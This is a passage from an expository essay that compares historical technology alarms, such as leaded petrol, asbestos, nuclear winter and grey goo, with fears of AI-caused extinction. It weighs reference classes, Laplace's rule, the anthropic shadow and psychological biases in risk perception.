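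The committee also traced how uncertainty builds up at each step of a famine estimate, from the targets to what burns, how high the smoke rises, how long it stays there, how crops respond and how people behave. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires, their smoke and the human response, and complained that most of the evidence about the oceans came from one climate model. It called for several teams to run the same cases and compare their results.

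A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the highest predicted death tolls depend on a long chain of assumptions, but the dissenting models have not shown that a large war would be safe for the climate. Decades without a nuclear war do not help decide between the competing models, because the warning only concerns what would happen after one.

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

People have also sometimes ignored correct warnings. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after inhaling the additive, some of them hallucinating violently, and dozens more fell ill.

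Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the greater danger was to the public. He expected lead poisoning to develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The companies suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925. An expert committee then compared a few hundred drivers and garage workers, found no clear poisoning after brief exposure, and saw no good reason for a ban. It asked for further studies, but the industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years.

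In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels doctors called normal were far above natural ones. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the refinery deaths. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. Both figures depend on models, but even a fraction of either would be a very large harm.

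Asbestos took about as long. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that its sharp dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who had died of scarred lungs after saying that the other ten people in his workroom were already dead. In 1930 a government study found scarring in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers it examined, and Britain introduced dust controls the next year. The controls covered only some factories and left out the builders and shipyard workers who later handled asbestos.

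Richard Doll linked heavy asbestos exposure to lung cancer in 1955, and five years later doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer. World production still rose until the late 1970s. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. Mesothelioma can take forty years to appear, so deaths will continue for decades after exposure ends.

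In both cases the product was useful immediately, the harm came later, and officials expected critics to prove the danger before restricting sales. By the time the proof was good enough, millions of people had been exposed. None of these critics predicted anything like extinction. Their experience shows that a warning can be dismissed for decades and still be right, but these warnings concerned a kind of harm that doctors could already see in patients.

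### The alarms compared

Insiders gave some of the best warnings and some of the worst, so a person's position is a poor guide to whether their warning is true. Warnings were easier to judge when someone could test the mechanism beforehand. Physicists settled the fear that the atmosphere would ignite with a calculation, and biologists largely settled the fear of escaped bacteria with experiments on mice. Even good evidence did not guarantee a response, as in the case of asbestos workers. Only the predictions of a burning atmosphere, a black hole, grey goo and the most severe nuclear winter described a threat to everyone on Earth.

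| Alarm | Scale claimed | Who warned | Testable in advance? | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers, 1930s | End of European civilisation | Insiders: politicians and air planners | Partly, from earlier raids | Civil defence and radar | Refuted, though bombing killed many |
| Famine, 1970s | Hundreds of millions dead | Outsider: a butterfly biologist | Partly, from harvests | Better crops, birth control | Refuted |
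| Burning atmosphere | Extinction | Insiders: bomb physicists | Yes, by calculation | Calculations, later repeated | Refuted |
| Collider black hole | Extinction | Mostly outsiders | Yes, by theory and observing old stars | Safety reviews | Refuted |
| Grey goo | Destruction of all life | Insider: an advocate of nanotechnology | Hardly, as no design existed | Expert reviews, revised warning | Faded; strictly still open |
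| Year-2000 fault | From billing errors to social collapse | Insiders: programmers | Yes, by changing clocks | Repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Averted; worst claims probably false |
| Ozone loss | Worldwide harm to health and crops | Outsiders: university chemists | Yes, by chemistry and measurement | Global treaty | Averted; recovery continues |
| Recombinant DNA | Epidemics, spread of cancer | Insiders: biologists | Partly, with animals | Pause, then rules, then relaxation | Contained; harm probably never likely |
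| Nuclear war | Mass death, perhaps collapse | Insiders and outsiders | No | Deterrence, treaties, safeguards | Open |
| Nuclear winter | Billions dead; extinction not excluded | Mostly outsiders: climate and space scientists | Only in parts, by models and fires | Research, arms-control campaigns | Open |
| Leaded petrol | Widespread slow poisoning | Outsiders: public health scientists | Yes, by long studies of exposed people | Brief suspension, then decades of sales | Ignored; the harm came |
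| Asbestos | Deadly lung disease | Outsiders: inspectors and doctors | Yes, by examining workers | Weak rules, late bans | Ignored; the harm continues |

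## What a record of failed predictions can prove

Many sceptics treat the history of false alarms as a reason to dismiss the fear of extinction by AI. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past predictions that technology would bring catastrophe turned out to be wrong.
2. The prediction that AI will kill everyone is another of the same kind.
3. It will therefore probably turn out to be wrong too.

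In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, its analyst James A. Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The political scientist John Mueller is more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), where he lists a century of failed forecasts and leaves readers to infer that the fear of AI will prove wrong too.

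### Hand-picked lists

Some of Lewis's examples are fair. The *New Republic* announced in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. Writers in the early 1970s thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now has more than 8 billion.

Other examples are weaker. Lewis cites a pundit's 2019 forecast that tens of millions would quickly die in the next pandemic, and he counts it as a miss because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. But that is roughly the number of deaths governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, which makes the pundit look nearly right. Lewis also includes the "zombie apocalypse", which nobody seriously forecast. He exempts nuclear war because he thinks it posed a real existential risk, which is reasonable but means that at least one famous technological alarm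 was not a panic.

Mueller's list is mostly about war. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anyone could prevent it. He was wrong to be so sure. But Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can "restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint helped prevent nuclear war, some of the failed predictions on his list may have been warnings of real dangers that people averted.

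A list of false alarms is easy to compile, but so is a list of warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner made a rare attempt to check alleged false alarms one by one. They collected 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless scares about health or the environment. They accepted a case as a genuine "false positive" only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists had at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

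Only four of the 88 cases proved to be false alarms: the swine flu that American authorities feared in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. About a third were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States. For another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real.

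Four out of 88 is about 4.5 percent, but that does not mean the other 95 percent of alarms are sound, because the first condition excludes every false alarm on which governments took no action. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but Hansen and Tickner classify it under "unregulated alarms", together with a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

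The second condition is very hard to meet, because scientists can rarely establish that something is harmless. At the time, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put just one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as undecided. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between phones and brain cancer, so phones may now count as a false alarm.

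Hansen and Tickner also started with cases that someone had already called false, so their sample of warnings was not random. They studied the regulation of health and environmental hazards, and their count does not show how often predictions of extinction fail. But it is a good reason to distrust published lists of false alarms until someone has checked the entries.

### Choosing a reference class

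The second premise depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event occurred. An insurer might estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction by AI has no reference class from which to estimate its probability. They admit that this is a matter of degree. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but forecasters could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. People have compared extinction by AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution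 and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

They direct this criticism at people who put the risk at, say, 10 percent. It applies equally to sceptics who think past panics make the risk tiny, because those sceptics also rely on a reference class.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule that makes the difficulty visible. If an event occurred in *s* of *n* past cases, the chance that it will occur in the next case is

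(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and alike, and that every possible base rate was equally likely before anyone looked at them. The figures below only illustrate how much the choice of class matters. They are not estimates of the risk from AI.

| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad list of feared technologies | 20 | 0 | 1/22 ≈ 4.5% |
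| A shorter list of predicted global catastrophes | 10 | 0 | 1/12 ≈ 8% |
| Experiments that some people feared would destroy the world: the first atomic test and two particle colliders | 3 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Other kinds of human that once shared the planet with our ancestors | 4 | 4 | 5/6 ≈ 83% |

Under Laplace's rule, a record of twenty failed alarms and no successful ones gives a 4.5 percent chance that the next alarm is right, which is close to Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent for a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Twenty failures are therefore less reassuring than they sound. A sceptic can fairly object that the rule overstates the chance of disaster. With no past cases it gives a chance of one in two, and with only three cases this starting assumption still accounts for most of the answer. The rule also leaves out the arguments for and against each alarm. Physicists had strong arguments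 that the atomic test and the colliders were safe, but the rule still gives 20 percent when applied to those experiments.

Someone worried about AI might choose the reference class in the last row. Neanderthals, Denisovans and two small-bodied island species all disappeared, while our own species survived. Researchers disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to those extinctions, and a computer program is not a competing species. Still, this comparison is hardly more arbitrary than comparing AI to the bicycle.

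A better reference class would contain alarms that resemble the one about machines in relevant ways. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel could drive passengers mad, but nobody seems to have explained how trains could kill everyone. If the class includes only inventions for which specialists described a route to human extinction and no accepted calculation had ruled it out, very few cases remain. Perhaps the only ones are the most severe nuclear winter and grey goo, and both are unresolved. This narrower class therefore supports neither the sceptic's low base rate nor a high one.

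### What survivors can learn from surviving

Shermer's "zero percent historical success rate" has another weakness. Nobody could ever have reported any other rate for predictions of human extinction, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to report it. Smaller disasters leave survivors, so if the famine Ehrlich predicted had come, people would have recorded that he was right.

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this kind of observation selection effect the "anthropic shadow". They argued that it makes people underestimate the danger from asteroids or huge volcanic eruptions when they judge by Earth's past. Ćirković had already illustrated the effect with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

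Suppose that in some past period a catastrophe had a probability *P* of happening. If it happened, there was a probability *Q* that life would recover and still produce human beings. Among all the possible histories that contain us, the share with a catastrophe in them is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. Survivors who took that as the true chance of the catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of about 5.5. If *Q* is zero, no survivor sees a catastrophe in the past, however great the danger was.

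The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is not really a bias. The formula applies to histories that contain us, but our existence is itself evidence, and people lose that evidence if they take their existence for granted. If a fatal catastrophe had a 50 percent chance of happening in one world and a 1 percent chance in another, survivors in both would see the same past, with no such catastrophe in it. But the safer world had a 99 percent chance of having survivors and the more dangerous one only 50 percent, so the survivors' existence favours the safer world by about two to one.

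An example from another philosopher, John Leslie, makes Thomas's conclusion easier to accept. A prisoner faces a firing squad, and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, but Thomas's answer seems better. It means that a long history of survival is evidence against a high risk, if people were exposed to the risk during that time.

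Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this kind of reasoning in 2019 to limit the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000 each year, the chance of lasting so long would have been

(1 − 1/14,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000006,

which is less than one in a million. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about 10 percent, so they considered the true rate likely to be below that as well. Even 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to only about 0.1 percent per century. They also considered whether a survivorship bias could spoil the result and thought it unlikely.

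This limit covers only asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases, which threatened people throughout those 200,000 years. The survival of early humans is no evidence about the risk from new technologies, because nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* had a similar limit. It covered "exogenous" catastrophes, meaning those unrelated to human activity or the level of technology. They could extend it to particle colliders only because cosmic rays cause similar collisions. No natural process provides a comparable test for superintelligence.

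### The coffee argument and a better one

LeCun has also compared AI to coffee. The comparison particularly annoyed Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. He objected that one mistaken fear cannot show that another is mistaken. By the same logic, he wrote, someone could conclude that AI must be a fish because a fool once denied that halibut were fish.

Looking for a better argument behind the comparison, Alexander also suggested that mentioning coffee might remind people that they have often panicked over nothing. But people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, so the reminder helps only if needless panics are more common than ignored warnings. He doubted that anyone had counted both.

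He noticed the same flaw in an argument on his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The story is a good reason not to call things impossible, but it hardly makes superintelligence more likely.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) are less even-handed. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, they write that sceptics who use the past to predict the future of AI are on "shaky ground". But they also argue from the past when they say that sceptics are wrong to call things impossible, because people a generation ago would have said the same of much that AI now does.

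A sceptic can make a better case by asking how much evidence of danger an alarm provides. Suppose one technology in a thousand could kill everyone, and experts always raise the alarm about such a technology. If they also raise it about one harmless technology in ten, a thousand technologies produce one true alarm and about a hundred false ones. Someone who knows only that experts are alarmed about a technology should then put the chance that it could kill everyone at about 1 percent. If experts raise the alarm about only one harmless technology in a hundred, there are about ten false alarms for each true one, and the chance rises to about 9 percent.

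These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound. Nobody has time to investigate every warning, and after many false ones it is fair to be unmoved by the mere fact that people are worried. *On Doomerism*, published in the online magazine The Hinternet, makes a similar point about the mood behind the warnings. It grants that there are "tremendous disanalogies" between AI and climate change, but suggests that people in the present age may be inclined to expect doom from one thing after another.

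The history of false alarms matters much less once someone has examined the reasons for a particular warning. A doctor who knows that most headaches are harmless still orders a scan if the patient has other worrying symptoms, and then relies on the result. Landau-Taylor accepts this in Palladium, although he thinks the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. He writes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate "apart from the broader trend". A sceptic who agrees has to identify which step in the argument about AI is wrong.

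### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the forecasts of the "doomer community" have been "nearly without exception, wrong". If that were true of their forecasts about AI, it would be better evidence against their current warnings than failed predictions about coffee, because it would concern the same people and the same subject.

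In his main example, however, Mock complains that the doomers did not foresee what the American government would do once they had convinced it that AI was enormously powerful. That may be a serious political misjudgment, but it is not a failed prediction of catastrophe.

The most common example of a false alarm about AI is GPT-2, a text-generating program that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and the press called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full one that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution looks excessive for such a weak model, though people did use better models to produce large amounts of spam a few years later. In any case, OpenAI had not predicted that GPT-2 would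 kill anyone.

A second example is the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. The letter had not predicted one by any particular date, but the public could easily take a call for emergency measures to mean that the danger is close.

Some proposed regulations also look too strict in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released Llama 2, a model trained with more than that, for anyone to download. Proposed safety limits are not forecasts, but setting one too low makes later limits harder to defend.

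Critics sometimes misread a deadline for action as a predicted date of extinction. The Hinternet describes a 2018 post, shared by the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, that seemed to say humanity had until 2023 to solve climate change. In 2023, the activist Charlie Kirk and others pointed out that humanity had not died out.

*AI 2027* may soon be cited as a failed prediction too. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) noted in November 2026 that the scenario's most likely year was about six weeks away, though he added that its authors' median dates were later. If 2027 passes without the advances it describes, the scenario will have been wrong about how fast AI would advance, but its darker ending does not place human extinction until 2030.

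Mueller has a different complaint, which is that people who give a 10 percent chance of extinction can never lose. If humanity is still here in a decade, he writes, they can claim to have been "90 percent right". That is true of a single forecast, but a series of them is easier to judge. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of twenty unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. The chance of that, if the forecaster's figures are right, is

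0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent,

which is unremarkable. For a forecaster who gave each disaster a 90 percent chance, it would be one in a hundred billion billion. A run of failures is therefore devastating for people as confident as Ehrlich and Morgenthau, and only mildly embarrassing for people who said 10 percent.

Sceptics have a record of predictions too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argues that Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the two took opposite sides on whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum easily the next year. Pinker's doubts about progress do not make him wrong about extinction, because a machine can become far more capable without killing anyone. Writers who warn of extinction and want to hold his record against him should accept being judged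 on the dates they got wrong.

To show that warnings about AI have failed, critics would need to cite a specific prediction that a particular model, or AI by a particular date, would cause a catastrophe. They seldom do, and many of the best-known warnings cover periods that have not yet ended. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said machines might become more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043.

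## Why the idea is easy to believe

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Few of them can have read Good or Bostrom, so most probably formed their view without studying the argument. Psychologists have found several habits of mind that may have contributed to this view, as well as others that lead people to ignore real dangers.

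### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both put nuclear power first. Experts on risk put it 20th, behind swimming and bicycles. The experts mostly ranked activities by how many people each killed in a year. The other groups' rankings depended heavily on how much they dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought an accident was to be fatal.

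Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reported a larger study, in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Most of the characteristics fell into two groups. A hazard scores high on the first, which Slovic called "dread risk", if people feel that they cannot control it and that it could kill many at once. It scores high on the second, "unknown risk", if it is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, while bicycles scored low on both.

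Superintelligence would presumably score near the top of both scales, though Slovic's respondents did not rate AI. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* essay, supports this guess a little by tracing the recent alarms over climate, Covid and AI to the same feeling of suddenly losing control. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* attributes the widespread fear of new technologies to a lack of answers. But Germans welcomed nuclear energy around 1957, when it was new to them, so novelty alone can't be enough to cause fear.

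High dread does not show that people are mistaken about a risk. Annual death counts are a good measure of the risk of swimming, but they give zero for any catastrophe that has never happened. Slovic thought the public's judgments contained some wisdom, because people were considering things that death counts leave out.

### Stories that come easily to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this availability. In a 1973 experiment, they played people recorded lists of 39 names, some with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others with the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

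Almost everyone can remember a film about AI causing human extinction. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors, an updated version of the revolt in *R.U.R.* Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggests that a person's view of AI may depend on how deeply they absorbed that film or *The Matrix*. Salon offers no evidence for this, but a 2018 survey experiment by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter provides a little. It found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or people who already distrusted such machines may have enjoyed the films more. The study also concerned weapons rather than extinction.

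Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent and the second's was 0.47 percent, although the break had to be at least as likely as the break and the invasion together.

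Each extra detail in *AI 2027* lowers the chance that the whole scenario will come true. But extinction by *some* route is at least as likely as any one scenario that ends in it, and people who cannot picture a route may rate the danger too low. Films can also lead people to underrate it, because a viewer who associates AI extinction with a metal skeleton may dismiss the idea as science fiction.

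### Seeing intentions in machines

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described it in purely geometric terms. Almost all the others saw people, typically a large bully chasing a smaller pair, and two saw birds.

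Chatbots seem much more like they have minds, because they reply in sentences and call themselves "I". In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and about two-thirds attributed at least some capacity to it. The more often people used ChatGPT, the more capacity they attributed to it. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) thinks that popular science fiction is partly responsible for such attributions, and that the fear of an armed AI that sets its own goals is exaggerated.

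Believing that a program has experiences is very different from fearing that it will kill everyone. In 2014 Adam Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. Those whose self-driving car had a name, Iris, and a human voice trusted it more than those whose car drove itself the same way but had neither. Seeing a mind in a machine may therefore make people trust it too much, which would be a reason to expect complacency about AI.

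People can also be right to treat a machine as having goals. Spiegel describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer attributes purposes to a system. A chess player does this when she assumes that the computer "wants" her queen, which helps her predict its moves. The assumption becomes misleading when she adds human motives she has no evidence for, such as resentment at losing.

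### Why false alarms can be worth having

The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse asks readers to imagine hearing a noise at a watering hole. It may be a lion, but it is probably something harmless. Suppose that running away costs 1 unit of energy and staying costs 1,000 if there is a lion. If *p* is the probability of a lion, *C* the cost of the alarm and *L* the loss it would avert, running is worthwhile when

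*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

Here *C*/*L* is 1/1,000, so a sensible animal runs whenever the chance of a lion is above 0.1 percent. At exactly 0.1 percent, 1,000 alarms use up 1,000 units and prevent one loss of 1,000 units. The other 999 alarms are false, but an animal that waited for better evidence would do worse over time.

Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept a detector that goes off when they burn toast in order to have one that never misses a fire. Martie Haselton and David Buss named the general theory error management in 2000. They argued that evolution favours whichever mistake is less harmful. Their main evidence came from asking students how strongly signals such as holding hands showed sexual interest. Men saw more of it in women's behaviour than women did. This evidence does not concern fear of machines, so the theory is only a plausible analogy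 there.

If it does apply, people should expect a long run of false alarms from a well-set detector. But the formula can't identify the true alarm, and it gives odd results for extinction. The loss is so large that almost any probability would justify a response, so a listener would have to heed every crank who described a big enough disaster. The burden of responding also depends on the action proposed. Publishing a warning takes little effort, but stopping AI research for decades might delay medicines that would save many lives. *L* includes only the loss that the alarm would avert, so it may be small if the warning comes too late or nobody acts on it.

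### Expecting the end

Many people already expect the world to end soon. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in their American sample said the world would end in their lifetime. VICE's *Americans Are Strangely Into the Apocalypse* cites other polls in which 29 to 39 percent of Americans believed in the end times.

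Billet's team measured how near people thought the end was, whether humans or gods would cause it, how much control they personally had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. The team then asked them about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater danger and supported more extreme action. People who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. Expecting the apocalypse can therefore make someone either more or less willing to act on a warning about AI. Some people also find the expectation comforting. Billet told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe their actions matter and that a utopia will follow.

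It is hard to know how seriously people mean these answers. In May 2012 an Ipsos poll found that one person in seven worldwide thought the end of the world was near, and 8 percent expected it that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few of these people seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them.

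The religious scholar Robert Geraci argues that some predictions about AI take their structure from religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compares popular books by Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the religious texts, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect a perfect one to replace it soon, where they will live in purified bodies. In the books about AI, people feel trapped in mortal bodies and expect to copy their minds into machines, in a future where intelligence spreads through the universe.

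The resemblance is much closer for the hopeful predictions than for the frightening ones. The writers Geraci studies mostly promise a kind of salvation, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die. Palladium also distinguishes Christian movements that awaited a permanent utopia from modern fears that technology will destroy society, although it finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar. The two kinds of prediction overlap somewhat, since Good thought the outcome might be either utopia or extermination. Any story about the end of the human era is likely to have something in common with the Book of Revelation, so comparing books can show that two sets of ideas are similar, but not that anyone believes the later one because of the earlier one.

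### When a prophecy fails

Critics who compare fear of AI to a cult often expect believers to keep believing after the dates they predicted pass. The usual source for this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe her. They reported that the group did little to win converts until the saucers failed to arrive, then recruited eagerly. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. He argued that people who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could not bear to admit it was false, and that each new convert made it easier to go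 on believing.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely untrue. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months. They had sent out announcements, published her messages in magazines, planned a book and tried to persuade visiting teenagers that they were among the elect. After the flood did not come, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

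The researchers had also influenced what they were studying. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the famous message only after this, saying that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, researchers and observers made up about a third of the members.

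Kelly also cites later studies that did not find the pattern. A Pentecostal group did not turn to recruiting after its predicted apocalypse did not happen, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and failed predictions reduced recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. Some scholars of religion still think that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than dissolved ones, which is another example of survivorship bias.

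The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruitment is too narrow, because Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. He also doubts that the book's flaws much weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's own team fits the theory fairly well, because they campaigned for their prediction even though it had failed.

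Kelly's account of what happened in 1954 seems more convincing. Sceptics can still suspect that people alarmed about AI will keep moving their predicted dates, but Martin's group is poor evidence for that.

### Reasons to look away

Normalcy bias is the tendency to treat signs of disaster as normal. A related experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968, shows how other people's calm can encourage it. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. When two actors sat with the student and ignored it, only 1 student in 10 did.

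The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* describes similar public indifference, with people having heard so many warnings of doom that AI "just needs to get in line". SmarterArticles considers it significant that 85 percent of the chatbot users in the YouGov survey called the programs at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence of complacency, because one person giving up a chatbot would barely change the risk of extinction. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raises the question of whether to keep saving for retirement. Saving is still reasonable for someone who believes AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, because that leaves a 90 percent chance of needing the money, setting other risks aside.

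People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80 percent dead to everyone dead was worse than going from peace to 80 percent dead. When the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future, about three-quarters thought so.

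Unlike the answers about birds, which are hard to defend, the answers about extinction may not be a mistake. Someone who cares only about people now alive can reasonably think the first 80 percent of deaths are worse than the last 20 percent. *The End of the World*, a research proposal from the Oregon Research Institute, suggests that some people may even be indifferent to human extinction or welcome it. Still, people who have not thought about the future that extinction would prevent may treat it as just a somewhat larger disaster.

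Motivated dismissal is rejecting a warning because one dislikes what would follow from accepting it. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told Americans about a scientific forecast of global warming together with a possible remedy. Among Republicans, 55 percent agreed with the forecast when the remedy relied on the free market, compared with 22 percent when it relied on government regulation. The experiment did not cover AI, but people whose salary, shares or hopes of a cure depend on the technology have similar reasons to doubt its dangers. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are "wishful", and that executives with fortunes and bunkers may be less safe than they think. She is sceptical of AI doom herself, and applies the same point to people who play up the danger.

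### What an explanation of belief can prove

O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls finding the paperclip story interesting mainly as a sign of how Silicon Valley's rationalism could become "a kind of madness". That may fairly describe some of the people he met, but concluding from it that the story is wrong would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of later experiments, and the daydream doesn't count against it.

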